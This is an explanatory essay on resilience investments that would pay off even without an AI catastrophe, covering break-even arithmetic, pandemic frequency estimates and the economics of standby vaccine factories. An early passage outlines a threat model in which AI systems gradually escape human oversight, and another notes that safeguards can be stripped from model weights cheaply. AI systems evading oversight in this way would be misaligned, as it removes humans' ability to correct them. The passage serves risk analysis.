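# Resilience investments that pay off whether or not AI risk materializes

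## What does it mean for an investment to pay off whether or not AI risk materializes?

Governments, companies and charities can spend money to limit the damage from an AI-caused catastrophe before anyone knows whether one is coming. Some of this spending would be useful even if the catastrophe never came: factories that can produce vaccines quickly, cleaner air in schools and offices, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of masks, and software with fewer security flaws. Advocates can therefore argue that the money is well spent whatever one's view of AI. Economists who study adaptation to climate change call such spending "no-regret" investment. Whether a measure qualifies depends on the size of its co-benefits (all its benefits other than lowering AI risk), its cost, and any new dangers it creates.

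### The dangers at issue

Two kinds of AI risk matter most here. One is misuse, above all for biological attacks and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped guide, notes that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI companies' security analyses also indicate that malicious actors, including groups associated with states, already use AI tools in their cyber operations. The fear is that AI might one day let a small group carry out attacks that have so far required a state. State-level attackers have already cut power to Ukrainian cities and damaged Iran's nuclear infrastructure without AI.

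The other risk is that people lose control of AI systems, which could happen without anyone intending harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a gradual version. Institutions hand over more and more decisions because AI seems cheaper or better at making them. The work becomes too hard for people to check, so they rely on further AI systems to audit it. Eventually, AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. If their goals were incompatible with human ones, the result could be an existential catastrophe.

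### Resilience and adaptation

Most proposals for dealing with these risks focus on the AI itself, such as by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what people ask of it, or restricting who has access to it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions and expect them to become less effective over time, partly because training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can also often remove its safeguards at little cost. These interventions can also limit beneficial uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease.

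Bernardi and colleagues also propose adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They describe a sequence of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact, and adaptation acts on the last three stages. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff names and addresses harder to find (avoidance). It can also train people to spot the emails and limit who may open sensitive files (defence). If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted on the servers reduce the value of the stolen files (remedy). Bernardi's companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares this with road safety, where seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down from around 1970 even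 as the number of vehicles kept rising.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Bengio and colleagues define it more widely, as a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. The wider definition is more convenient for comparing investments. For a biological attack, screening DNA orders is resistance, because it makes the attack less likely. Early detection and contact tracing help absorb the shock, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics speed recovery, and stronger international biosecurity rules are a form of adaptation.

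Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, count stockpiles as "coping capacity" and DNA screening as "adaptive capacity", and note that writers use "resilience" to mean an attribute, a process or an outcome. A hospital's backup generator is a remedy under Bernardi's scheme and absorption under Bengio's, but the economics of buying it are the same either way.

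A more serious difficulty is that the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts to build resilience against AI to be uneven and largely untested. Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and for most measures there is little concrete evidence of how well they work in an AI context. The examples in their catalogue of measures come from hazards that did not involve AI. Researchers therefore often know something about how a measure performs against an ordinary epidemic or hacker, but much less about how it would perform against an attacker with advanced AI. Measures that pay for themselves on ordinary hazards alone are attractive partly because the case for them doesn't depend on this missing evidence.

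### Where the idea of "no regret" comes from

Planners of dams, ports and housing faced a similar problem earlier, because what they build may stand for a century in a climate nobody can forecast with confidence. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis (2011) write in *Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* that a country that prepares for two degrees of warming may find out too late that it faces four, while preparing for four may waste scarce money if that warming never happens. Better models do not always help. For Ghana, one climate model projected a fifth more rain by the end of the century and another projected 30% less.

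*Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (Hallegatte, 2009) had already listed five ways to decide under such uncertainty. The first is to choose "no-regret" strategies, which "yield benefits even in absence of climate change". The others are to prefer reversible options, buy safety margins, favour "soft" measures such as long-term planning over construction, and shorten the horizon of decisions. A later set of slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* (Hallegatte, 2010), placed most disaster risk reduction in the no-regret class. *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues, 2012), a World Bank paper, gave the standard examples: fixing leaks in water pipes, keeping new housing off flood plains, and building sea walls in coastal cities where storm surges already justify them at today's sea level.

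Related work has tried to count the benefits of such projects beyond the losses they prevent. *The Triple Dividend of Resilience* (Tanner, Surminski and colleagues, 2015) distinguished the losses avoided when a disaster strikes from the economic activity that follows when people feel safer investing, and from the other uses of what gets built. Appraisals typically count only the avoided losses. *The Triple Dividend of Building Climate Resilience* (Heubaum, Brandon and colleagues, 2022) reported that the benefits that arrive without a disaster are often larger than the losses avoided when one comes.

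The largest attempt to quantify such payoffs is from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. WRI (2025) examined 320 adaptation projects in 12 countries, costing $133 billion in total, and found that more than half of their documented benefits occur even if no climate disaster happens. For example, irrigation channels let farmers vary their crops in normal years, and evacuation centres can double as community hubs. The full paper, *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation*, puts the expected return at over $10.50 per dollar within ten years. If half of that return came without a disaster, each dollar invested would still return about $5.

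That last step is less certain than it looks. Only 8% of the appraisals put a money value on all three kinds of benefit, so nobody can simply split the $10.50 in two. WRI takes the missing values to mean that the true returns are higher. But the returns are projections, and *Strengthening the Investment Case* sampled only projects that development banks and climate funds had already approved, so the weaker proposals had presumably dropped out. The finding supports the view that benefits in disaster-free years can be large, but it can't be used to estimate the return on a vaccine factory or a rewritten operating system.

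### Three different claims

Someone who says that an investment pays off regardless may mean that it beats doing nothing in every scenario. They may instead mean that it has positive expected value if AI causes no catastrophe, so that it produces a gain on average across those futures, weighted by their probability. They may even mean that it is the best use of the money. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

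Hallegatte and colleagues illustrate this with the case of a government choosing among three plans to control floods and irrigate farms below a forested valley. Plan X is one medium-sized dam with canals, Y is two smaller dams with some forest management, and Z is a small dam with ponds, earthworks and a lot of forest management. The table gives their rating of each plan in four possible futures.

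| Plan | Much like the past | Heavier rain, more logging | Less rain, same logging | Less rain, more tree-planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ++++ | −− | ++ | + |
| Y | +++ | + | +++ | ++ |
| Z | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ |

Suppose that a plus means "better than building nothing" and that each sign is worth one point, a cruder scoring than anything in the original. Y and Z then beat building nothing in every future, but X does not, because heavy rain brings erosion, silt and floods. X may still be the best bet. If there is a 90% chance that the past is a good guide and a 10% chance of heavier rain, X scores 3.4 on average, Y 2.8 and Z 2.0. Y overtakes X only once the chance of heavier rain passes 25%. A plan can therefore be good in every future without being the best choice on average, and the best choice on average can carry a 10% chance of bitter regret.

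The term "no-regret" has covered both of the weaker claims. MarineSpecies Traits Wiki's *No-regret measures*, an entry on coastal management, defines them strictly as measures worth taking "no matter which event actually happens". Hallegatte and colleagues apply the term to both mending leaking pipes and building sea walls. Mending a leaking pipe comes close to the strict standard, since it saves water every year. A sea wall doesn't meet it, because the wall brings no benefit in a calm decade and is worth building only because surges are likely enough and costly enough.

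The looser standard is the workable one for measures against AI risk, because hardly any disaster preparation would meet the strict one. Under the looser standard, a no-regret investment is one whose expected benefits outweigh its costs and any new hazard it creates, even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Such an investment may still do less good than another project would with the same money.

### The arithmetic

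The definition fits in one line:

**Net value = B + p·r·L − C − H**

B is the expected co-benefit and C is the cost. H is the expected harm from any new hazard the investment creates, as when a tool that finds software flaws for defenders to fix also finds them for attackers to use. The middle term is the AI-specific benefit, where p is the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe during the life of the investment, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of that loss the investment would prevent.

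B is the sum of an everyday benefit and a non-AI disaster benefit. The everyday benefit is what a measure yields in a year without any disaster, such as fewer colds or fewer software faults. The non-AI disaster benefit is what it yields in a pandemic, attack or outage in which AI plays no part, multiplied by the chance of that event. An attack that would have succeeded just as well without AI also belongs in B. Only attacks that AI causes or makes possible belong in the AI-specific term, because including the same epidemic in both terms would count it twice.

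With p at zero the middle term vanishes, and the investment is no-regret if B ≥ C + H. (At exact equality it merely breaks even.) If B falls short, the measure may still be worth buying, but now only for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely enough. The threshold is the break-even probability:

**p\* = (C + H − B) / (r·L)**

A hypothetical programme costs $10 billion, yields $7 billion in co-benefits and creates no new hazard. An AI-caused catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the programme would avert 2% of that, or $200 billion. The co-benefits leave $3 billion of the cost uncovered, so the programme is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe over its lifetime is above 1.5% (3 divided by 200), or roughly 0.15% a year over ten years. A new hazard with an expected cost of $1 billion would raise the threshold to 2%. With no co-benefits and no new hazard, the threshold would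 be 5%.

So co-benefits can matter a great deal even when they don't cover the whole cost, because they lower the probability a buyer must assign to the AI risk to justify the investment. Suppose a sceptic puts p at 0.1% and a worrier puts it at 10%. On the invented figures, with no new hazard, the sceptic expects the programme to lose $2.8 billion and the worrier expects it to gain $17 billion. If B rises from $7 billion to $11 billion, the sceptic expects a gain of $1.2 billion and the worrier a gain of $21 billion. Both now expect a gain, so they can agree on the programme while still disagreeing about AI.

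The threshold is very sensitive to r, the number with the least evidence behind it. If the programme would avert 0.2% of the loss instead of 2%, the break-even probability rises from 1.5% to 15%. At 0.02% it would be 150%, so no belief about AI could justify the purchase. If a measure does nothing against a particular danger, such as an AI system that has escaped human control, then a large L for that danger adds nothing to the measure's value. People who argue loosely about resilience often multiply a huge loss by a probability without asking what share of the loss a measure such as an air filter would prevent.

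Hallegatte and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. AI risk is surely one of these. A break-even probability helps somewhat, because judging whether p lies above or below a threshold is easier than forecasting it, but r and L remain uncertain. The values of separate measures also do not simply add up. For example, Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights continued to be late because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

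A claim that an investment is no-regret also raises the question of why nobody has made it already. Hallegatte asked this about flood protection in Mumbai, where adaptation could reduce losses below their present level even before any change in climate. He suggested several possible reasons, including imperfect capital markets, a lack of political will, the weak economic position of the people at risk, and fragmented institutions. For AI, Bengio and colleagues point to benefits spread so widely that no single party has enough reason to pay for them, and to developers who bear only some of the cost of the risks they create. Funding for resilience has been small so far. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set aside up to £4 million for its grants on safeguarding societal systems, whereas private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's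 pledge of $25 billion is much larger than the Institute's grants, though it also covers other causes.

The investment may also have costs that its advocates left out. Stricter building rules in Paris would lower energy use and protect people in heat waves, but Hallegatte notes that they would also raise rents and make it harder for poorer households to find a home. These costs belong in C. Even when the total is positive, some people may be worse off and regret the investment.

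### Which measures yield which benefit

The most commonly proposed measures have co-benefits from different sources. The grouping below is a rough guide to where to look for them, and several measures could change groups once the figures are available.

| Measure | Main co-benefit | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air, including far-UVC (ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne pathogens in occupied rooms) | Everyday | Fewer colds and less flu; also slower spread in a pandemic |
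| Memory-safe programming languages and secure design, which rule out whole classes of software flaw | Everyday | Fewer faults and emergency repairs; also fewer ordinary break-ins |
| Pandemic preparedness, such as early detection and vaccine capacity | Non-AI disaster | Natural epidemics and laboratory accidents |
| Stockpiles of masks, drugs and vaccines | Non-AI disaster | The same, if the stock suits the disease |
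| Hardened power, water and hospital systems | Non-AI disaster | Storms, outages and ordinary cyberattacks |
| DNA synthesis screening | Non-AI disaster, probably small | Deliberate attacks by people who need no help from AI |

Unlike the other investments, DNA screening does nothing about natural epidemics, so the case for it depends more on the AI-specific term, or on screening being so cheap that a small B is enough. Indoor air is at the opposite end because people catch respiratory infections every winter. If the equipment works and is affordable, the benefit should show up within a year or two, and researchers can measure it.

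### Why a good investment can sit unused

Two investments with the same expected value can look quite different to the people who paid for them if one provides steady everyday benefits and the other helps only in a rare disaster. Suppose a stockpile of protective masks costs $1 billion and lasts ten years. The chance of a pandemic that requires the masks is 2% a year, and in such a pandemic they would prevent $10 billion of losses. The chance of at least one such pandemic in the decade is about 18%, so the expected benefit is roughly $1.8 billion, well above the cost. But there is about an 82% chance that the masks will expire unused, and an auditor would then find that the $1 billion had saved no lives.

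The auditor would be wrong to conclude from this alone that the purchase was a mistake. Devpolicy's *Getting real about adaptation to climate change* compares adaptation with buying a financial option, which gives the holder a right to trade at an agreed price. If the market moves the other way, the holder loses only the price of the option. An unused stockpile is like an option that expired. Whether it was a good buy depends on its price, the odds at the time, and whether the masks would have worked, and one quiet decade is weak evidence about any of these. But the same reasoning can excuse almost any waste, because a buyer who overestimated the odds or bought masks that would have failed also ends the decade with a full warehouse.

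Politicians have to defend such purchases in years when nothing happens, which may be one reason advocates stress everyday benefits. Experiments on climate policy have tested how far this persuades people. Planners can sometimes design disaster investments to provide everyday benefits too, as with the evacuation centres that serve as community hubs. Similarly, hospitals can be allowed to use stockpiled masks and drugs and replace what they take, but this works only as long as somebody keeps paying for the replacements.

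## How often would severe pandemics come without any help from AI?

The case for vaccine factories, stockpiles and early detection depends heavily on the chance of a severe pandemic in which AI plays no part. To estimate that chance, researchers start with a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened before. Counting only the worst pandemics gives a poor estimate of the base rate, because the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 came about a century apart, and two events are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 50 years from one in 200. Better estimates also use the many smaller epidemics on record, either by fitting a curve to them or by building a simulation from them.

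### Fitting a curve to four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled a record of 476 epidemics since 1600. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths divided by the world population at its start and by its duration in years. An epidemic that kills one person in a thousand worldwide over two years has an intensity of 0.5 per thousand per year.

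The severity analysis used only the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines and drugs have ended many later ones. The data included the duration and death toll of 182 of these. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and only the dates were available for the remaining 105. The analysis also excluded diseases that were still spreading, such as HIV/AIDS and COVID-19.

The intensities fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians often use for extreme events. Above a threshold of 0.001 per thousand per year, the probability that an epidemic reaches intensity i or more, once it has begun, is:

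**H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−0.71)**

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics that exceed the threshold. The exponent, −0.71, determines how quickly epidemics become rarer as intensity increases. At the high end, a tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic only about five times less likely, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. Human height has a thin tail, since people 2.2 metres tall are rare and nobody is 22 metres tall.

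The risk also depends on how often epidemics begin. That rate varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues calculated the risk separately for successive 20-year windows. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 per thousand per year, and the formula gives any one epidemic a 0.35% chance of matching it. Their results imply roughly 0.7 new epidemics a year between 2000 and 2019, so the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is now about 0.25% a year, or once in 400 years. Around 1918, when epidemics began more often, it was once in 91 years. A conventional model with a constant rate would have put it at once in 235 years.

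When Marani and colleagues wrote, COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per thousand, and they estimated that a pandemic at least that intense occurs once in 59 years. They also assumed that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns, quarantine and contact tracing, and estimated that a pandemic that severe occurs once in 209 years. Their headline figure, a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, refers to this hypothetical version and to a lifetime of 100 years. The same calculation gives about 82% for the pandemic as they measured it.

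The result also depends on which deaths one counts. The World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the number that governments reported as COVID-19 deaths. Using that toll changes the estimated frequency of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 on Marani's curve from once in 59 years to roughly once in 110.

### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) built a simulation instead in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. Most of them worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, and much of the model's code is proprietary. For each simulated outbreak, the model draws the virus's contagiousness, incubation period and fatality rate from ranges based on past outbreaks, and selects a starting location. It then tracks the infection day by day through thousands of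 local populations linked by flights and commuting. Better-prepared countries respond sooner, and a vaccine may become available. The model produces 100,000 possible versions of the next year, most of them uneventful.

Averaged over all of these, respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year. Viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola kill only 26,000, mostly in Africa. A pandemic that kills at least as many people as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any year. The World Bank's later published version, with a map dated May 2025, keeps these headline figures.

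The 2–3% figure is based on deaths that governments would report, and COVID-19 had caused 6.5 million reported deaths by the end of 2022. The main tables in the later version by Madhav and colleagues also include unreported direct deaths, and give a 4.2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people. They put COVID-19's direct deaths at 11 to 12 million in 2020 and 2021. The yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least as many people as COVID-19 did would then be about 4%.

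The two methods agree fairly closely about 1918, given how different they are. At Marani's intensity for 1918, a three-year pandemic would kill about 1.7% of the world's population, or some 130 million people today. Madhav's simulations produce a toll of that size about once in 200 to 330 years, compared with Marani's once in 400. The technical annexes in Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the volume that contains the later version, give a pandemic as severe as 1918's a much lower chance, under 1% in ten years, but that comparison uses only reported deaths.

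These estimates are also higher than earlier ones. Victoria Fan, who published a paper on expected pandemic losses with Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers in 2017, called them "much larger" in her foreword to the 2023 paper. The increase is partly due to wider coverage, since Madhav's previous estimates concentrated on influenza, whereas coronaviruses now account for 890,000 of the 2.5 million expected deaths. The new figure covers only deaths, so lost income, lost schooling and lasting illness would be additional.

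### What a yearly rate means over 25 years

A vaccine factory may last for decades, so the chance of a severe pandemic during its lifetime can be much higher than the chance in any one year. If the yearly chance is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one pandemic in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. At 3% a year, it is about 53%.

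| Event, or something worse | Source | Chance per year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza, by intensity | Marani and colleagues | 0.25% | 6% |
| COVID-19 without controls, by intensity | Marani and colleagues | 0.5% | 11% |
| COVID-19 as measured in 2021, by intensity | Marani and colleagues | 1.7% | 35% |
| COVID-19, by reported deaths | Madhav and colleagues | 2–3% | 40–53% |
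| 10 million direct deaths | Madhav and colleagues | 4.2% | 66% |
| 100 million direct deaths | Madhav and colleagues | 0.6% | 14% |

The 25-year figures assume a constant yearly risk. In Sharma's annexes, the 66% in the table rises to 79% if the yearly risk grows by 3% a year and falls to 57% if it shrinks by 2% a year. Disagreement about the trend therefore has a limited effect on planning over 25 years.

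### When the average depends on events nobody has seen

A cost-benefit calculation needs the average loss from an event as well as its probability. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) argue that the average of past pandemic losses is misleading. They applied extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to major pandemics of the past 2,500 years and found an extremely heavy tail.

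Suppose the probability that a pandemic kills more than x people falls in proportion to x^(−α). The average toll is then the sum of the contributions from successive tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 million deaths and 10 to 100 million. If α is 2, each range adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the total soon levels off. If α is 0.71, the value Marani and colleagues found for intensity, each range adds about twice as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

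A real pandemic cannot kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite. But its size depends on how the curve bends near that limit, where the historical record has no events. Marani's curve, extended past its data, implies that once in 1,000 years an epidemic would kill about 2% of the world's population per year. Over three years that would be some 470 million deaths, roughly twice the toll that Madhav's simulations produce at the same frequency. Marani's curve also implies that once in 10,000 years an epidemic would kill about half of humanity within a year. Nobody should put much trust in that last number, but an average calculated from the curve would depend on it.

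Exponential growth is a plausible reason for such a heavy tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has a heavy one. If deaths grow as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and t is time, a modest difference in r becomes a very large difference in deaths. When r follows an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become rare, the death toll follows a power law. Its α is inversely proportional to t, so the tail gets heavier the longer an epidemic grows unchecked. In this simple model, stopping growth early makes the tail thinner as well as saving lives in the typical outbreak.

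Researchers still disagree about how heavy the tail is. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyzes Cirillo and Taleb's data. A power law with α of 0.344 fits pandemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, but a truncated log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, fits almost as well. The two curves are nearly the same over most of the record but give different probabilities for the most extreme events. The data are therefore consistent with an infinite average death toll but don't establish it.

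The simulations give a finite average, but it also depends mostly on rare events. Only 1.4% of the respiratory outbreaks that Madhav and colleagues simulated killed more than 50 million people, but these caused 68% of all the deaths. A planner who ignored anything rarer than once in a century would leave out 58% of the expected loss. A planner who counted the whole average loss as preventable would overestimate the benefit of a measure that fails in the worst pandemics. For example, a stockpile that is useful only in pandemics that kill fewer than 50 million people could prevent at most about a third of expected deaths, even if it worked perfectly in those pandemics.

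Cirillo and Taleb conclude that planners should base decisions on the extremes and not on expected averages. To judge whether an investment is no-regret, it seems better to be more cautious and count only its benefits in pandemics of a size that has occurred. If those benefits alone exceed the cost and any new hazard, the analyst doesn't need to settle the argument about the tail. If they don't, the conclusion depends on where the analyst cuts off the curve, and an advocate can get almost any benefit-cost ratio by moving the cutoff.

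### How far to trust the estimates

Old death tolls are often guesses. Marani and colleagues tested how much this mattered by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50% in either direction and refitting the curve 10,000 times. The curve's shape changed little. The test accounts for random errors in the numbers but not for epidemics missing from the record, and they acknowledge that changes in monitoring may have distorted the data for earlier centuries.

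Simulated estimates still depend on a short history. In Sharma's annexes, the gap between influenza pandemics averages about 30 years, based on past pandemics. The rate for viruses like SARS is 0.114 a year, or four events in 35 years. Simulating a hundred thousand years can show what such outbreaks might do, but it adds no information about how often they begin. Madhav and colleagues publish confidence intervals that reflect only the sampling of simulated years. They decline to give one for the 2.5 million average because it would suggest false precision.

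Medicine and travel have also changed, with opposite effects on the risk. Marani's severity curve comes from a world without modern vaccines, so it may exaggerate the deaths a similar virus would cause today. But infections now spread faster. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people, six of whom then boarded international flights, and Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto had outbreaks within days of Hong Kong's first reported case. Madhav's model includes both vaccines and air travel. When tested on the 2009 influenza pandemic, it predicted the timing of the peak to within a few weeks in most countries. That pandemic was mild, though, and Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that in a far worse one, governments might respond much more forcefully or society might collapse.

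The most contested question is whether viruses are jumping from animals to people more often. Medical Xpress' *Study* (2023) reported that Ginkgo researchers had analysed four groups of viruses, including Ebola and the first SARS virus, and warned that these could kill 12 times as many people in 2050 as in 2020. REPPARE's *Rational policy over panic* (2024), a report from a University of Leeds research project, re-examined a chart and the data behind it. An expert panel had presented the chart to the G20 as evidence of an exponential rise in such outbreaks. Better testing complicates the question, since laboratories now find outbreaks that would once have gone unnoticed. The trend also looks less simple in Marani's long record, where the chance of a pandemic like 1918's is lower now than it was in 1918. Even if new diseases began to emerge three times as often, such a pandemic would recur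 only once in 127 years.

### Accidents and attacks

Madhav and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound because they leave out laboratory accidents, diseases carried by mosquitoes and other insects, bacterial epidemics, and viruses still unknown to science. Including laboratory accidents would require a model of the safety practices at particular laboratories. Marani and colleagues do not separate epidemics by origin, so their counts could include an unrecognized accident. Scientists still dispute how COVID-19 began. If it escaped from a laboratory, including it in the natural rate and then adding a full allowance for accidents would count it twice.

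Deliberate release is the larger omission. Madhav and colleagues exclude it because they would have to model the capabilities and strategies of terrorist groups. Marani's severity data stop in 1945, before modern biotechnology existed. These studies therefore don't estimate how often attacks would occur, even without help from AI, and the rate of natural epidemics can't be used as a substitute. The omission makes the estimated benefit of vaccine factories and early detection too low. The 2–3% yearly chance of another COVID-19 doesn't support investing in DNA synthesis screening, which guards only against deliberate attacks.

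## What does pandemic preparedness cost, and what is it worth?

To decide how much to spend on preparing for pandemics, a government needs to know how often pandemics occur, how much they cost, and how much of that cost a given programme would prevent. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates all three for one measure, factories that stand ready to make vaccines. It finds that spending $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards would leave the world about $500 billion better off. Nearly all of this benefit comes from reducing the harm of pandemics that AI did not cause, so if the estimate is roughly right, the factories are well worth funding even if AI risk never materializes.

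### From a pandemic rate to a yearly loss

Glennerster and colleagues start from Marani's curve for the intensity of epidemics. They count a detectable epidemic in seven of the last 20 years of the data, which implies that a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 comes once in 105 years, or about a 1% chance each year. Marani's own estimate is higher, at once in 59 years, mainly because their count implies half as many new epidemics a year as his. The yearly chance in Madhav's simulations is also higher, at 2–3%. To keep the heavy tail from dominating the result, Glennerster and colleagues cap intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, which matches the highest scholarly estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths over three years.

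They then put a price on three kinds of loss. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average. For lost output, they fit a line through five outbreaks (the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19), which implies that an epidemic ten times as intense causes roughly three times the loss of output. For lost schooling, they assume that every epidemic has the same ratio of lost future earnings to lost output as COVID-19, which cost at least $10 trillion in future earnings and $13.8 trillion in output. The total is $712 billion a year, of which deaths account for 73%. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) presented an earlier version of this estimate, $800 billion.

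The $712 billion is an average over a long future in which losses grow as people get richer. With the paper's growth rate of 1.6% and discount rate of 4%, the expected loss in the first year is about $427 billion. At $1.3 million per life, the deaths in that figure come to roughly 240,000 a year, a tenth of the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues expect. The estimate of deaths is therefore conservative, but the estimate of output losses rests on a line through five points, which is weak evidence.

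### What the factories would add

The programme would build enough capacity for 24 billion courses of vaccine a year. Its goal is to vaccinate 70% of the world's population, about 5.5 billion people, within six months. It needs the extra capacity because factories would have to start work before anyone knew which vaccine would succeed. Glennerster and colleagues assume that 30% of the capacity would be making a successful vaccine from the start, another 40% could switch to one later, and the remaining 30% would be useless in that pandemic. They also allow a 20% chance that no vaccine works.

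A third of the capacity would make mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for a piece of the virus. Manufacturers can adapt these vaccines to a new virus relatively quickly. The mRNA capacity costs $1.50 per yearly course to build and other capacity costs $3, for a total of $60 billion. Replacing the 8% of capacity that wears out each year costs about $5 billion.

Glennerster and colleagues compare having the factories ready with starting to build them when the pandemic arrives, as happened in 2020. Starting then would supply at most 4.5 billion courses a year, and the vaccination campaign would finish about seven months later. They count only the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19, and assume that vaccines can avert at most half of the harm. On these assumptions, having the factories ready adds $539 billion in benefits and $35 billion in costs, for a net gain of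 $504 billion. The added benefit is only about 6% of the $8.4 trillion in discounted losses expected from that pandemic, so other measures would be needed to address most of the damage.

The $35 billion is less than the cost of building the factories for two reasons. Governments would need less emergency construction during the pandemic, when prices are high. More importantly, drug companies would rent the factories between pandemics to make ordinary vaccines. This rent is the programme's everyday benefit, and under the model's assumptions it would recover 70% of the cost.

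### When the case fails

Glennerster and colleagues tested their result by changing one assumption at a time. The programme stops being worthwhile only if pandemics are about 20 times rarer than assumed, or if vaccines can avert 3% of the harm instead of 50%. But several assumptions could be wrong at once, so the table uses their formulas to calculate costs and benefits, in billions of dollars, for some combinations of changes. The first two rows match their published results.

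| Pandemic rate | Harm vaccines can avert | Factories rented out | Added benefit | Added cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 50% | Yes | 539 | 35 | 504 |
| Half | 50% | Yes | 336 | 43 | 293 |
| Half | 25% | Yes | 168 | 43 | 125 |
| A quarter | 12.5% | Yes | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| As assumed | 50% | No | 539 | 138 | 401 |
| Half | 25% | No | 168 | 156 | 12 |
| A third | 17% | No | 81 | 163 | −82 |

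With rental income, the programme breaks even if pandemics are a quarter as common as assumed and vaccines a quarter as useful. A pandemic like COVID-19 would then occur about once every 420 years, far less often than Marani or Madhav estimate. Without rental income, halving both the frequency of pandemics and the usefulness of vaccines removes nearly all the gain.

The rental assumption looks optimistic. It is hard to see who would rent factories that make 24 billion courses a year, three for every person alive, on top of what the world needs for routine vaccination. A new virus may also resist every vaccine design, or many people may refuse the injection. Reserve factories sometimes fail too. During COVID-19, contamination kept the American company Emergent BioSolutions from fulfilling its reserve contracts to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Even so, the programme has a positive expected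 value unless several things go wrong at once, and a smaller version may be safer. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that half the capacity would cost $30 billion up front and still produce a net gain of $303 billion.

### How preparation saves time

The vaccine estimate includes the value of only one way to gain time. Earlier detection can gain more time, because an undetected outbreak grows exponentially. If infections double every week, authorities who detect an outbreak four weeks sooner find it at one-sixteenth the size. Contact tracing and quarantine are then far more likely to contain it, and vaccine developers can start work sooner.

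Standard wastewater tests look for the genetic sequence of a known virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software can compare these fragments with known pathogens and flag unfamiliar sequences that become more common from week to week. The method therefore does not require knowing in advance which pathogen to look for, but it is demanding because a new virus may make up a tiny fraction of what is in the water.

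*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the RAND research institute, estimates what the United States would need to catch a virus that infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. It proposes reading 145 billion short genetic fragments a day from aircraft waste at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer fragments a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. The study assumes a nearly ideal response from governments and the public, so the design shows what could be technically possible more than what a real warning would achieve.

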